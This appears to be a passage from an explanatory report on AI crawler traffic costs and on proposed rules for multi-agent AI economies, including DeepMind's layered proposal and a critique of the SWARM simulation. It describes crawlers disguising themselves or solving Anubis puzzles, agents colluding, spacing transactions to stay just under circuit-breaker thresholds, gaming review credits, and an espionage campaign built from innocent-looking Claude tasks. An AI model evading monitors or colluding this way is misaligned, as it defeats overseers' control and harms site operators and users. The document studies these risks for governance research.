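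Around May 2025, Wikimedia also noticed an unusual amount of apparently human traffic, mostly from Brazil. After improving its detection of automated programs, it concluded that much of this traffic had come from programs built to look human. In October 2025 it reported that, with the corrected figures, human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It linked this fall to AI answers and social media, which give people information without their visiting the site. A site can therefore have more traffic to pay for and fewer readers who might donate or edit.

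Stenberg said that curl's website delivers 75 terabytes a month, largely to automated programs. He said a sponsor carries that traffic and absorbs the cost, but other projects aren't so lucky.

### Blocking crawlers by name

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, but compliance is voluntary. The site can also block crawlers by name, which works well as long as they identify themselves accurately. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, reported in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, which cost it over $5,000. After Read the Docs blocked the AI crawlers it could identify, the bandwidth it used for downloads fell by 75%.

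But a crawler can identify itself as an ordinary browser. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of switching to disguised crawlers when websites blocked its declared ones. Perplexity denied this and said that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. Even a firm that handles traffic for millions of websites may therefore struggle to prove who sent a request. Blocking by name also shuts out crawlers that identify themselves while letting disguised ones in.

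### Proof-of-work at the door

Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes a visitor's browser do a small calculation before loading a page. It uses the same kind of puzzle as Hashcash, a proof-of-work scheme once proposed to limit email spam. A browser that solves it receives a pass, normally valid for a week.

When the software project GNOME introduced Anubis in March 2025, only 3% of about 81,000 requests over two and a half hours passed its test. The other 97% may have included readers who gave up or had turned off the scripts that Anubis needs, as well as crawlers.

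The calculation itself takes a crawler very little computing time. In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy worked out the time needed at a common setting, which takes 65,536 attempts on average. A server that makes two million attempts a second needs about 0.03 seconds. Ormandy had found about 11,500 websites using Anubis, and one such server could earn a pass to all of them in six minutes. Since a pass covers many pages, the computing time per page is close to zero.

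Anubis therefore seems to have worked mainly because many crawlers didn't run the script. That advantage lasts only until their operators adapt, and in the same month Codeberg, a site for sharing software code, said some AI crawlers could now solve the puzzles. A site can make the puzzles harder, but that hurts readers first. A phone 100 times slower than Ormandy's server already needs about three seconds, and some visitors to GNOME's site reported waiting a minute or more. People who block scripts for privacy can't get in unless the site makes an exception.

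### Charging crawlers

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets websites charge for each page a crawler takes. It works as follows:

1. The crawler requests a page and identifies itself with a cryptographic signature.
2. The website replies that payment is required and states its price.
3. The crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it on to the website.

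Ordinary readers don't have to solve a puzzle or pay anything. Unlike Anubis, the system also gives the website money to spend on its servers. But a site owner is likely to charge as much as buyers will pay, which may be much more than the traffic costs, so the charge isn't necessarily corrective.

Charging crawlers also requires strong blocking. If a site charges $1 per 1,000 pages and disguising a crawler costs $0.20 per 1,000, the crawler's operator saves money by disguising it. The site has to detect crawlers well enough to make evasion more expensive than paying, but better detection may block more human readers by mistake. The fees may also force small search engines, archives and academic researchers to stop crawling sites that large AI companies can easily afford.

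Wikimedia's paid Enterprise service delivers articles to companies in a form that software can use directly, so customers have less need to crawl the public site. In January 2026 Wikimedia named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners. However, Wikipedia stays free for everyone else, including crawlers whose owners have chosen not to pay.

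## Rules proposed for economies of AI agents, and their test in simulation

arXiv, curl and Wikimedia all changed their rules after a flood had begun. Some researchers want to write the rules for AI agents in advance, before large numbers of agents trade and delegate work to one another. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a detailed plan in December 2025. In April 2026, two other researchers tested similar measures in a simulation called SWARM.

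### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Tomašev and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task a human can, may first appear as a patchwork of cooperating agents. In their example, one agent plans a financial report, another searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis. None of them could produce the report alone, so testing them one at a time would miss what they can do together. Such tests could also miss harm, because agents that pass individually may still collude or fail to coordinate when they interact.

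Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the problem with a hundred fishing boats. A radio message reports whales ahead, and 90 boats turn back. The other ten carry on and return with a catch, so the cautious captains have less reason to turn back next time. In this example, a harbourmaster could solve the problem by fining the ten culprits. But Bariach and Law also make the stronger claim that even if every agent is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend, the group may not be.

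This has some experimental support. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated how opinions spread among agents running on nine language models. An agent counted as aligned if it kept to its default position. Conformity could move whole populations to the opposite position and keep them there. Tests of isolated agents would miss this, but readiness to conform is a trait of each agent, so a better individual test might detect it.

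*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Groups of these agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on the ethical criteria. Researchers at City St George's, a London university, warned in August 2026 that some risks may appear only at particular group sizes, so a test with ten agents could miss what happens with a thousand.

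Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws a similar lesson from three real cases, including the attack on Hugging Face. But the agents in that attack broke rules they understood, so we can learn little from it about groups of well-behaved agents. The espionage campaign built from innocent-looking tasks for Claude is a better example.

Bariach and Law still call aligning individual agents essential, since an environment with safer agents is more likely to be safe overall. Tomašev and colleagues likewise want every agent in their market to be individually aligned.

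### How the DeepMind proposal would work

The proposal has four layers:

- Market design covers the rules, prices and technical limits that apply inside the market.
- Baseline agent safety sets standards for each agent, such as resisting malicious prompts and stopping when an authorised overseer intervenes.
- Monitoring and oversight looks for new dangers while the market is running.
- Regulation adds legal liability, common standards, insurance and international agreements.

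The market would be separate from the open internet, with controlled channels for anything that enters or leaves. Imagine that agents there buy and sell research summaries and keep them in a shared database. One company's agent starts 200 copies of itself, and they fill the database with near-duplicates. The market could respond in stages:

1. It charges a fee for each entry, based on how closely the entry resembles existing ones. Duplicates make searches more expensive and less accurate for everyone else, so this is a corrective charge. An entry that is 95% redundant costs a lot, while a new and verifiable one costs little.
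2. If the copies keep writing, the surge triggers the lowest tier of a circuit breaker. The market raises the copies' transaction costs or puts a rate limit on them.
3. If the surge spreads to other agents, the market pauses all non-essential activity until overseers have identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.
4. Every agent has a cryptographic identifier tied to its legal owner, and this also applies to agents that other agents create. Investigators can therefore trace all 200 copies to the company.
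5. If an independent AI overseer finds that the copies acted maliciously or negligently, the company forfeits the deposits it made before they took on high-stakes work. The market can also cancel their credentials.

Only the last stage requires identifying a culprit. The fee and the rate limit must be applied to an account, but nobody has to establish fault. The table shows which of the main measures in all four layers require identifying a culprit.

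| Layer | Measure | Does it need a culprit? |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled channels to the outside world | No |
| Market design | Charges for externalities | No, only an account to bill |
| Market design | Slowing particular agents | No, only an identifier |
| Market design | Pausing the whole market | No |
| Market design | Loss of reputation, credentials or deposits | Yes |
| Agent safety | Tests before entry | No |
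| Monitoring | Tracking risk across the market | No |
| Monitoring | Tools for tracing the cause of a failure | Yes, when used to assign fault |
| Regulation | Legal liability | Usually, though the culprit could be a whole group |
| Regulation | Insurance premiums based on risk | No |

Tomašev and colleagues suggest basing liability for groups of AI agents on corporate law, which can hold a company responsible without identifying which employee caused the harm. This would make attribution easier, but somebody would still have to decide which agents belong to the group.

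### Weak points in the proposal

The layers back one another up only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one danger in ten, and their failures are unrelated, one danger in 10,000 gets past all four. But several of the measures depend on the same register of identities, so a company that registers its agents under a false owner has less to fear from a ban, a lawsuit or a higher insurance premium. It can still lose its deposit, because the market already holds the money.

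Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that whoever controls the central infrastructure, whether a powerful company or a group of agents, could disable the safeguards or turn them against others. They also expect capable agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for instance by spacing out transactions to avoid a circuit breaker, so they propose keeping the triggers secret and varying them.

A secret trigger is reasonable for a pause, since a pause doesn't accuse anyone. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, because traders couldn't rush to sell before a threshold they didn't know. But a secret rule is a poor basis for taking someone's deposit, because a company can't instruct its agents to obey a rule it has never seen. One of Wachter and Pronovost's conditions for punishing hospital staff was that the staff knew the rule.

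A fee based only on the similarity of entries would discourage agents from independently confirming the same fact, even though a redundant second entry may be valuable as confirmation. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that the market would need a separate way to estimate value for each kind of problem. They also suggest tiny taxes on messages between agents to prevent spam, but warn that these have downsides.

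Safety checks also take time and money, so a careful agent could lose customers to a reckless one. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that buyers will pay extra for. That works only if buyers can tell careful agents from reckless ones, which would require a very reliable reputation system.

The proposal contains no experiment and ends by calling for test environments. *Institutional AI* responded with a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry costs and how evidence is reviewed. In its companion experiment, fines reduced collusion between two simulated firms.

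### When no one operator can set the rules

A market like this needs an operator with authority over all of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, also considers agents without one. It distinguishes three situations by how much governance the agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents. An insurer whose own agents process claims can change their instructions or switch them off without asking anybody. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. If the insurer's agents negotiate with those of 50 repair garages, the insurer can withdraw its own agents, but it can't impose a charge or rate limit on everyone. In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The insurer may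 receive claims from agents it has never encountered, and it directly controls only its own agents.

The July attack spread from OpenAI's test platform, where OpenAI controlled every agent and could stop them all, to Hugging Face, which had no authority over the agents that broke in and could only lock them out. Email has no central authority either, but Google and Yahoo were large enough to impose their rules on bulk senders.

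The framework identifies who can act on each risk and which risks fall to nobody. It doesn't recommend policies. It also leaves out cases in which a person or company breaks the agreed rules, so it offers limited help against the equivalent of a spammer, who would ignore any voluntary agreement.

### The SWARM simulation

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) built SWARM to measure the benefits and drawbacks of rules like those in the DeepMind proposal. In each interaction, one agent makes a proposal to another. Nobody can observe whether the result is beneficial or harmful, so SWARM estimates *p*, the probability that it is beneficial, from progress on the task, the amount of rework, objections from automated checks and the other agent's engagement.

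The interaction has an expected surplus *S*, which the two agents divide, and an expected harm to others *E*:

*S* = *p* × *s*⁺ − (1 − *p*) × *s*⁻

*E* = (1 − *p*) × *h*

Here *s*⁺ is the gain from a beneficial interaction, *s*⁻ is the loss from a harmful one, and *h* is the harm that a harmful one does to others. The agent that made the proposal then receives:

payoff = *θS* − *τ* − *c* − *ρE* + *wr*

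The first term is the agent's share of the surplus, *τ* is any payment to the other agent, and *c* is the cost of taxes and penalties. *ρ* is the fraction of the harm that the agent pays for. The last term rewards a good reputation. The other agent's payoff has the same form, except that the other agent gets the rest of the surplus and receives *τ*.

In the baseline scenario, *s*⁺ is 2, *s*⁻ is 1, *h* is 2 and the agents split the surplus equally. An interaction with *p* = 0.7 has a surplus of 1.1 and an expected harm of 0.6. Each agent gets 0.55 from the surplus, and if *ρ* is 0, neither pays for the harm.

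Aiersilan and Savitt measure harmfulness by what they call toxicity, the average of 1 − *p* over all accepted interactions. Their formula for *p* only gives values between about 0.12 and 0.88, so toxicity can't fall below about 0.12 even if nothing goes wrong. They concede they haven't calibrated the formula against human judgements. An appendix gives hostile agents an average *p* of 0.098, which is below the formula's minimum, so at least that figure can't come from the formula as stated.

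SWARM has seven controls, or levers: it can tax transactions, freeze agents, reduce old reputations over time, audit interactions at random, charge for harm, require deposits and penalise suspicious patterns between pairs of agents. Aiersilan and Savitt tested seven scenarios, each with five random seeds, on small populations of five to ten agents. Nearly all the agents followed scripts. Honest agents do good work, opportunists do uneven work, deceptive agents look helpful without achieving much, and adversarial agents try to cause harm.

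### The cost of strict rules

The headline result is that strict governance reduced total welfare by 40%, from 181.38 to 108.50, while toxicity stayed at 0.300. But the two scenarios differ in more than their rules. The strict scenario adds an opportunist and an adversary to the baseline's five agents, its harmful interactions do 50% more damage to others, and the gains and losses from each interaction are larger. Since its population is worse, the unchanged toxicity could even mean that the strict rules helped.

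A fairer test changes one lever at a time in the strict scenario. The table shows the results for the freeze rule, which suspends an agent when its own running toxicity exceeds a threshold.

| Threshold for freezing an agent | Toxicity | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 (strict scenario) | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

A threshold of 0.35 lowered toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26% compared with a threshold of 0.80. At 0.20 the results were worse on both measures, probably because the rule tended to freeze honest agents as well. According to the appendix, honest agents have an average *p* of 0.742, which means a toxicity of about 0.26, above the 0.20 threshold. The simulation used only seven agents and five runs per setting, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

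Aiersilan and Savitt call SWARM's freeze rule a circuit breaker, but it works more like a suspension. It freezes only agents whose record looks bad, whereas a halt on a stock exchange stops everyone. The results therefore don't test the market-wide pause in the DeepMind proposal. Individual freezes can still shut down a market, though. In a scenario with four honest and four hostile agents, all interactions eventually stopped.

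Another scenario includes agents that aim to stay just inside the freeze limit, the behaviour Tomašev and colleagues predict. This scenario had the highest welfare, 354.80, but a toxicity of 0.353. The programmers scripted the behaviour, so the result doesn't show that agents would discover it themselves. It's also unclear how much the agents gained from the limit, because the scenario froze agents only above 0.80.

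### A price that the agents couldn't respond to

Charging for harm appeared to do even worse. When *ρ* rose from 0 to 1, so that each agent paid the full cost of the harm, total welfare fell from 262.14 to −67.51, while toxicity stayed at 0.3150.

Toxicity was the same to four decimal places at all six levels of the charge, and so was its variation between runs. The agents evidently did the same things at every level, and the simulation just deducted more for them as the charge rose. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their scripted agents treat such charges as "mere accounting penalties" and can't adapt to them. The result therefore provides no evidence about whether a charge would deter agents that can adapt.

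Part of the fall in welfare also comes from SWARM subtracting the same harm from both agents' payoffs. In the earlier example, the agents share a surplus of 1.1 and do 0.6 in harm to others, so the interaction is worth 0.5 to everyone together. At *ρ* = 1, SWARM subtracts 0.6 from each agent's payoff, which makes their combined payoff −0.1. At *ρ* = 0, it doesn't subtract the harm at all.

Total welfare appears to be the sum of both agents' payoffs. If so, the harm counts exactly once when *ρ* is 0.5, where welfare was 97.32. Because the agents' behaviour never changed, 97.32 is a better estimate of the economy's welfare at every level of the charge. The figure of 262 is too high because it ignores the harm to others, and the charge did not reduce the economy's actual welfare.

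The transaction tax has a similar problem. The payoff formula subtracts the tax without giving the money to anyone, whereas a real toll like New York's raises money that the city can spend. Raising the tax from 0% to 30% therefore cut welfare from 136 to 72, and Aiersilan and Savitt describe the tax as a pure loss. Raising the chance of an audit from 0% to 50% hardly affected toxicity, but the agents follow scripts, so the risk of an audit can't deter them.

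A companion simulation produced more encouraging results. At the full charge, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher when the standard for accepting an interaction could adapt than when it was fixed. Welfare recovered further when agents could learn to do better work after a rejection. These results suggest that charges work better when the standard or the agents can respond to them. However, the adaptive standard itself may account for much of the improvement, because rejecting bad interactions reduces harm even without a charge.

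Aiersilan and Savitt also applied SWARM's scoring to language models. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B made eight times as many proposals as scripted agents but received similar payoffs. In a market with deceptive traders, GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades. These tests show that SWARM can score language models, but they don't show how the models respond to different charges.

In one test, Claude agents instructed to be safe received slightly worse toxicity scores because the software counted their cautious language as a lack of cooperation. A market that based its fines on such a score would penalize agents for being careful.

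### How agents and institutions adapt to rules

Agents may respond to a rule by organising themselves in ways that its designers didn't expect. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, illustrates this with a journal for AI researchers. To submit a paper, an operator would have to spend credits earned by reviewing other papers. This would address one cause of arXiv's overload, since anyone who created work for reviewers would have to do some reviewing too. But operators could earn credits with superficial reviews, or agree to approve one another's. Similarly, a public record of decisions could help overseers find mistakes but also help agents coordinate without permission.

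*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds that institutions themselves adapt to new capabilities and incentives, which can create new risks. For example, if a market required insurance, insurers might settle on one cheap safety test. Developers would train their agents to pass it, and those agents could share the same blind spots.

Törnberg therefore wants to test rules experimentally before relying on them. Researchers would give groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources, and change only the rules. They would also vary rules in combination, because two rules that work separately may undermine each other. SWARM's comparison of its baseline and strict scenarios lacks this kind of control.

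Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, call for test environments in which researchers can adjust the rules, the agents' freedom of action and the group's size. They consider programs that rigidly follow a trading strategy to be a society of the firms that wrote them, not of agents. By that standard, SWARM's main results are evidence about the scripts more than about AI agents. Lee and colleagues add that very strict rules could suppress the behaviour researchers want to study, while capable agents might get round the rules and spoil the experiment. Turn-taking might work in a small group but fail in a large one if agents flood the channel to get in first.

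*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also points to a proposal to test whether rules, monitoring and sanctions prevent agents from overusing shared computing power or memory, and whether the group can recover after a failure. Recovery is worth measuring because a rule that occasionally fails may be tolerable if the damage is easy to repair.

An experiment could compare the two main responses directly by placing identical groups of agents under four regimes: no intervention, removal of the most harmful agents, a charge on every agent, and both measures together. Testing groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would make 12 combinations. The six that involve removal would each need a second version in which banned agents can return under new names, bringing the total to 18, or 360 runs at 20 runs each. The agents would have to be able to change their behaviour in response to the charge,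 and the researchers would have to count the harm only once and include the money collected.

Törnberg would measure what the agents achieve separately from whether they stay within human instructions, since a rule could improve one and damage the other. He designed and runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents in which researchers could try some of these rules. Independent tests would be especially useful because he runs the journal himself. They could show whether agents follow the goals people set for them but, as Törnberg notes, not whether those goals are legitimate.
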